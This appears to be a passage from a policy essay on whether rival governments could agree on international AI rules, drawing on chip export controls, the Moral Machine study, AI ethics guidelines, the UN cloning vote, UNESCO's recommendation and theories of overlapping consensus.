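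A government can weaken a rule without repealing it, by failing to enforce it. In early 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's worldwide chip-licensing rule and would replace it. The replacement, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, did not come until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions in the administration over overseas sales of advanced chips, especially Nvidia's. Chip sellers gained from the delay, though none of this proves that lobbying caused it. Other countries would want to know which American department would enforce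 a treaty, and whether Congress could make it act.

Exemptions are another target for lobbyists. The November rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use to recommend products or posts, because officials consider these systems less dangerous. Under a treaty with the same exemption, inspectors would have to check that a company was not using the chips for its recommendation system to train a frontier model.

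### Holdouts and poorer countries

A country that stays out of an accord can benefit from the members' restraint without accepting any limits itself. It could also attract companies that want to avoid those limits. The countries best placed to do this have the electricity, land and foreign investment to host large data centres, though some have never built a frontier model. An accord between the United States and China would need these countries' cooperation.

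The American rule relies mainly on pressure. It requires licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials see a high risk that the chips will end up in Chinese hands. Chips for companies based in the United States are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. An American company in Jakarta can therefore get chips more easily than an Indonesian university, even if the university would let inspectors see how it uses them.

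At the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, a week after the rule came out, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked instead for every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", Xinhua reported. Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South.

The summit's proposal for regional pools of chips could meet part of this demand. Members could use a pool of 1,000 H100 chips, costing about $30 million, to train models large enough to need a licence under Trager and colleagues' scheme. They would therefore gain experience of licensing as well as access to chips. But if Washington or Beijing supplied the chips and could still switch them off, poorer countries would have access with little say.

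Giving them a voice means letting them help decide which projects the pool accepts and which risks justify a refusal. A wealthy country might prioritize preventing engineered pathogens, while a poorer one might care more about a medical model in its own languages, or about foreign companies using its citizens' data. More chips would ease some of these disagreements, but others are about what AI should be allowed to do.

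## Whether countries can agree on moral standards for AI

A shared AI authority would have to decide which uses of AI are wrong and which risks are worth taking, and governments disagree about both. How much this matters depends on how deeply they disagree and how much agreement an accord needs.

### Forty million decisions about a driverless car

The largest attempt to measure moral disagreement about AI is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose whom it should kill. In one case the car could drive straight on and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

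Each session had 13 dilemmas, drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The site varied nine features, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Because it combined the features at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. For example, young characters had a 0.49 higher probability of surviving than old ones, which means that respondents choosing between the two saved the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. The other strong preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

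The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, which fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for high-status characters.

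These groups mostly gave different weights to the same considerations. Nearly half a million respondents also answered questions about themselves, and no division by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. But small differences in weight can still lead to opposite rules. Suppose a country counts every life as 1 and adds a bonus y for a child. Its cars should save one child instead of two pensioners only if

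1 + y > 2, or y > 1

A country with a bonus of 0.9 and another with a bonus of 1.1 almost agree, yet they would give their cars opposite instructions.

The sample is the study's main weakness. Inside Science notes that the participants were volunteers with internet access, and quotes the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asking who the right people are to make such decisions. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not match any country's population, and warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word. The scenarios were also unrealistic because they specified with certainty who everyone was and who would die. Participants did not have to decide how much risk of a disaster to accept, as a licensing authority would. The experiment is therefore better evidence that moral priorities vary between cultures than that governments could not agree on rules for frontier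 models.

### The same words with different meanings

Organisations that publish ethical guidelines for AI appear to agree much more. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, and found eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. The agreement was weaker than these counts suggest, because the documents used the same words for different duties.

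| Principle | Guidelines that include it | Some guidelines ask for | Others ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publication of source code | Explanations in non-technical language |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Less bias in data and decisions | A right to appeal, or a fair share of AI's benefits |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Protection from bodily injury | Protection from discrimination or loss of privacy |
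| Responsibility | 60 | Humans alone to answer for what AI does | AI to be accountable much as a person is |
| Privacy | 47 | Technical measures, such as collecting less data | New or adapted laws |

Some of these duties conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who control their own data may refuse to share it. A duty to avoid harm whatever the benefits also conflicts with a duty to balance risks against benefits. Two governments could promise "fair and transparent AI" and then pass laws that a company could not obey in both countries.

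The documents also came from a narrow group of countries. American and British organisations issued more than a third of them. The list includes no document from an individual African or South American country, and none from China.

More recent work suggests the problem has continued. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that many participants thought widely adopted ethical frameworks fail outside the cultures that produced them, because they assume a particular view of harm, fairness and appropriate behaviour. Participants also blamed institutions that leave little room to adapt the frameworks, and inequalities in who gets to take part. The paper does not show how widely the public in any country shares these opinions.

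### Speech and surveillance

Laws are better evidence of what governments will insist on than guidelines are. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. European law starts from the rights of the individual. One purpose of the EU's AI Act is to protect the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include the freedom to hold opinions and to receive information without interference from public authorities.

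If a user asks a chatbot for the best arguments for replacing the governing party, a full answer could break the Chinese rules. A European authority that ordered the company to suppress that answer would probably violate the Charter. Rewording a shared standard could not satisfy both laws, because the two governments want opposite results.

The contrast is less sharp elsewhere in the same laws. China's rules also forbid discrimination, and Europe does not protect all speech. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, which the American constitution generally protects, so a global standard for political speech would divide the United States from Germany as well as from China.

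The EU's AI Act bans scoring people on their social behaviour where this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It also bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Chinese law lets the authorities install cameras that identify people in public where public security requires it. Both systems weigh privacy against security, but European police can use live facial recognition only for a short list of purposes, while Chinese authorities can justify almost any use of these cameras on grounds of public security.

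GPPi describes a wider division between approaches that emphasise innovation and security and those that emphasise regulation and rights. The United States strongly protects speech, but on regulation it is closer to the first group because it opposes heavy rules.

### Why these differences are hard to settle

Negotiators can often compromise over money or numbers, but they find it harder to compromise over whether citizens may criticise the state, because a government that believes criticism endangers public order will see even a limited right to criticise as a danger. Each side may also sincerely believe that the other's rule harms people.

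Governments also do not speak for everyone they govern. Chinese dissidents might prefer the European rule on speech, and some Europeans might welcome more cameras. Even careful public bodies can depart from popular opinion. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that driverless cars must not distinguish between potential victims by age, although respondents to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to save the young. Awad and colleagues do not think governments must follow such preferences, but they warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. An accord on values could therefore satisfy every government and still lack public support. If governments agreed to respect each other's censorship, it could even help them censor their own citizens.

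Countries that had little part in writing a standard may also see it as an imposition. According to GPPi, the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention, and a fairly narrow group of like-minded states took part. If those states later invited China or Nigeria to join, they would be asking them to accept a finished moral framework.

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) warns against treating each culture's ethics as impossible to compare with any other's. That view protects local values but can end in stalemate, because nobody can cooperate without giving up something essential. The paper proposes that cultures develop ethical standards together from the beginning. The resulting standards would be easier to accept, but developing them would take time, and the approach offers little help when two governments have already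 passed incompatible laws.

Governments can also use culture as an excuse, for example by calling the imprisonment of journalists a national tradition. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), a commentary on using human rights to govern AI, still argues that a human-rights approach must consider cultural values, for both philosophical and practical reasons.

### The vote on human cloning

In 2001 the United Nations began work on a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned human being. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for medical research and do not let it develop into a baby. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, the George W. Bush administration pushed for a worldwide ban on both. Britain and several other countries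 allowed the research and intended to continue it.

In November 2004 the UN General Assembly's legal committee avoided a divisive vote on a treaty on human cloning by deciding to draft a declaration instead. The declaration asked states to ban human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicted with human dignity and the protection of human life. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). Another 36 members were absent, so 44 per cent of the membership voted for it. The declaration was not binding, and Britain said at once that its support for stem-cell research would not change.

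Many of the countries that voted against the text, including China, India, France and Britain, said they wanted a ban on reproductive cloning. Singapore's representative said that states still agreed unanimously on that point and that others had "hijacked" the negotiations. Norway had banned both kinds of cloning at home, but voted no because the text lacked consensus.

Both sides wanted to protect human life. Nigeria's representative called sacrificing one life to serve another an "inconceivable paradox", because he counted the embryo as a life. South Africa saw therapeutic cloning as a way to protect life, because it might help patients. As in the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, a shared phrase hid a disagreement about who or what it covered.

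The vote did not follow the usual alliances. China voted with Britain, France, Japan and India, while the United States voted with Germany, Saudi Arabia and Costa Rica. Countries might divide just as unpredictably over AI questions, such as whether a chatbot may act as a child's companion or help someone to die.

The treaty to ban reproductive cloning failed even though almost everyone accepted that aim, because some states would not agree to it unless it also banned therapeutic cloning. An AI accord could fail in the same way. If some governments refused to ban AI help with biological weapons unless the text also dealt with "harmful" political content, countries might not agree on either rule.

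A government that regarded an embryo as a person could see a treaty banning only reproductive cloning as approving the destruction of embryos, so separating the two questions was not a neutral solution. People who want to prohibit superintelligence might similarly see a licensing treaty as permission to build it. Drafters could reduce this problem with a clause stating that the treaty does not approve anything it leaves out.

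### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2021, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a text on AI ethics. All 193 member states, including China and Britain, agreed to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers every stage of an AI system's life, from research to disposal. It bases its standards on human rights and dignity, calls for respect for cultural diversity, and acknowledges that poorer countries have had too little say in debates on AI ethics. It also opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos called such technologies invasive while promoting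 this ban, but did not name any country that used them.

The members include governments known to use AI for such surveillance, often against minorities and dissidents, as IPS (2021) noted. They could support the text because it asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", so voting for the clause on surveillance did not require them to stop any of it. The unanimous vote is therefore very weak evidence that these governments share a moral view of surveillance.

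The recommendation has still been useful. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says that UNESCO has helped almost 60 governments, most of them African, Caribbean or Latin American, to assess their readiness and draft plans. A government writing its first AI law can start from the text instead of copying an American or European one. But the report also notes that terms such as "fairness" and "accountability" remain open to local interpretation, which makes the text easier to adapt but a poor basis for one country to judge another.

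Governments continue to meet under UNESCO's framework. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reports that more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended a forum in Riyadh that September. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a research centre issued the joint statement, so it did not commit the other governments.

### Agreement without shared principles

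The cloning declaration and UNESCO's text both tried to state common values. Some philosophers and lawyers think people can agree on binding rules without such a statement.

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with incompatible religions and moral beliefs could live under the same just institutions. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which everyone accepts the same rules for their own reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not decide what people believe. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps only while it lacks the power to win. An AI accord based only on fear of a rival would be a truce, and a country that gained a decisive lead would have no reason to keep it. If its people also thought that what the accord forbids is wrong, they would still have a reason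 to keep it after taking the lead.

Rawls was originally writing about citizens of a single democracy, who share courts and a history of living together. Applying the idea to rival states is more ambitious, but it has at least one precedent. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) cites the philosopher Charles Taylor's argument that Western and Buddhist thought can support the same human rights, although they differ on how special human beings are.

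The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorised, in which people agree on a particular practice without settling the principles behind it. Judges do this when they agree that a defendant should win but disagree about why. For AI, an overlapping consensus might be that nobody should build weapons that kill indiscriminately, while an incompletely theorised agreement might only require models to refuse certain questions about 40 named pathogens.

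Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They recommend it when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement seems impossible to resolve soon. They hoped to bring together researchers worried about AI's present harms and researchers worried about more powerful systems later. Both groups might want limits on AI-generated disinformation, for example, the first because it misleads voters now and the second because a misled society will handle later dangers badly.

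Stix and Maas identify three weaknesses in agreements whose parties have not discussed their reasons for agreeing. The parties may not know when such an agreement will break down. An early compromise can also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. And if the text is vague, the parties have neither settled their differences nor agreed on what to do. Stix and Maas contrast a vague promise of "responsible AI development" with a certification scheme with specified safety tests, which gives developers something to do.

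These weaknesses would be more serious between states than between researchers, because a government that discovers the parties meant different things may feel deceived and leave the treaty. Negotiators could reduce this risk by working through hard cases before signing and setting a date to review the rules.

In a 2020 paper on whose values AI systems should follow, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, argued that developers need principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, and do not need to discover the true morality. Two of the three ways he discussed to find such principles are looking for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, and using Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will have in society. A government that did not know whether it would lead the world in AI or have no AI companies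 would probably want protection from accidents and a share of the benefits. Real governments do know their position, so the veil is more useful for judging whether a treaty is fair than for getting one signed.

Gabriel's remaining method is to combine people's views through voting or a similar procedure. Suppose three countries rank privacy, security and economic growth:

| | First | Second | Third |
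|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Privacy | Security | Growth |
| Country B | Security | Growth | Privacy |
| Country C | Growth | Privacy | Security |

Two of the three countries prefer privacy to security, two prefer security to growth, and two prefer growth to privacy. Whichever value they put first, a majority prefers another, so the result may depend on the order in which they vote on the values. A vote on a specific rule, such as whether companies must report serious accidents, avoids this problem because it has only two options.

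One objection to all these methods is that agreements without shared reasons may have too little substance. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues discuss the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's concern that such norms lose all moral content, and a related concern that they will be fragile. They answer that a rule is more robust if several traditions support it, because it doesn't depend on any one of them. This is convincing for cases that everyone had in mind when they agreed, but less so for new cases, on which the traditions may disagree.

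### Mistrust mistaken for moral difference

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, writing from Cambridge and Beijing, also think people overestimate moral disagreement between East Asia and the West. They argue that misunderstanding undermines trust between these regions more than people often suppose, and fundamental disagreement less. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott calls their paper fairly remarkable and says it received surprisingly little attention outside academia.

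In November 2019 the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for failing to protect personal data, though Western commentators often assume that China cares little about privacy. China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, with most of the scores coming from financial institutions, but many Western accounts described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Chinese discussions of the West, in turn, often treat American life as typical of all Western countries and miss Europe's different approach to privacy.

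Language barriers make these mistakes harder to correct. Chinese researchers usually read English, but few English-speaking researchers read Chinese. The paper recommends translating important documents, exchanging researchers and running joint projects. These steps would cost far less than almost any inspection scheme, and would help inspectors and negotiators understand what they read.

The examples support a narrower conclusion than the paper's optimism might suggest. Banning an app protects people's data from a company but not from the state, which is the main worry of European critics of China. The paper also appeared before China required chatbots to uphold socialist values, and a European could understand that requirement and still object to it. The paper accepts that deep disagreements will remain, including over the relationship between the individual and the state.

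The paper's strongest point is that countries can still cooperate on some issues despite these disagreements. They can set different rules for AI in healthcare, where they may weigh benefits and drawbacks differently, but they still need common rules for military systems that could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. The paper suggests starting with threats to safety and security, which matter in every culture.

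### Three rules

Of the rules under discussion, a ban on AI help with biological weapons should be the easiest to agree on. A religious government might support it because killing the innocent is a sin, a liberal one because people have a right to life, and a military one because an epidemic would infect its own troops. Most states have already accepted the underlying principle by joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

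Moral disagreement also arises over what counts as help. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a terrorist or from someone designing a vaccine. A cautious model would refuse both, which would most harm scientists in countries with few laboratories and few experts to consult. Their governments could reasonably object that richer countries were making themselves safer by holding back poorer ones. A list of forbidden tasks, with access for approved laboratories in every country, would address much of this objection. This would be an incompletely theorised agreement of the specific kind that Stix and Maas recommend.

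Countries need even less moral agreement to accept a duty to report serious incidents. A government can want to know that a foreign model has escaped even if it shares none of the other country's values. The obstacles are mostly secrecy, embarrassment and fear of helping a rival, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues would call problems of trust.

Deciding which AI incidents count as "serious" still involves a moral choice. The EU's AI Act includes certain breaches of fundamental rights, along with deaths and major damage to infrastructure. Beijing might want to include a model spreading forbidden political content. A shared definition could leave out both rights breaches and political content by covering only deaths, large-scale hacking, and models that escape their developers' control. Each country could keep a longer list at home. Some Europeans would regret leaving out rights, but they would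 keep their existing protections.

There is no comparable overlap on limits to political speech. Governments could all sign a promise that AI should "respect public order and freedom of expression", but China and the EU would each read it as support for their existing laws. The promise might also help a government use licences for censorship. A better accord would state that it does not cover political opinions and that no member may use the accord's safety tests to judge them.

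Governments might agree to a narrower rule on speech that bans using AI to impersonate each other's citizens, since most object when another state secretly tries to influence their public. Their reasons would differ, such as protecting elections or protecting the ruling party. But the rule could not cover openly published foreign news, which some governments also regard as interference.

### Who decides what is safe enough

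The plan to agree on safety and leave other values aside assumes that safety is a technical matter, which is only partly true. Engineers may be able to estimate the chance of an accident, but they cannot calculate how large a chance people ought to accept.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would kill a million people in any country that allows it. The expected toll is

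1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

A country with too few doctors expects an AI model to save 500 lives a year, so it wants to license it. A country with good hospitals expects the model to save only 50, so it refuses. They agree about how dangerous the model is and value lives equally, but reach opposite decisions. A third country might refuse even if the model would save 500 lives a year, because it regards the sudden loss of a million people as far worse than the same number of deaths spread over 10,000 years.

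The choice becomes harder when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. Jobin and colleagues note that weighing risks against benefits gives different results depending on whose well-being counts. If an accident in the first country could spread to the second, the people of the second would face a danger their own government had rejected. A strict global standard would protect them but deny treatment to patients in the first country.

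No safety standard is morally neutral, but countries can still agree on one. They apply common safety standards to aircraft without a shared theory of what a life is worth, and they could similarly compromise on a numerical limit on risk for AI. Aviation was an easier case, though, because most of the people at risk have chosen to fly, while an escaped model could harm people who never chose to take the risk.

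An accord could limit how much risk a country may impose on others and leave each country to decide what it accepts at home. A country could then license a model if it could show that an accident would stay within its borders. It could plausibly show this for software that recommends treatments in its own hospitals, but much less plausibly for a frontier model connected to the internet. Other countries, including those with no AI industry, would need a say in how much risk was acceptable from such a frontier model.
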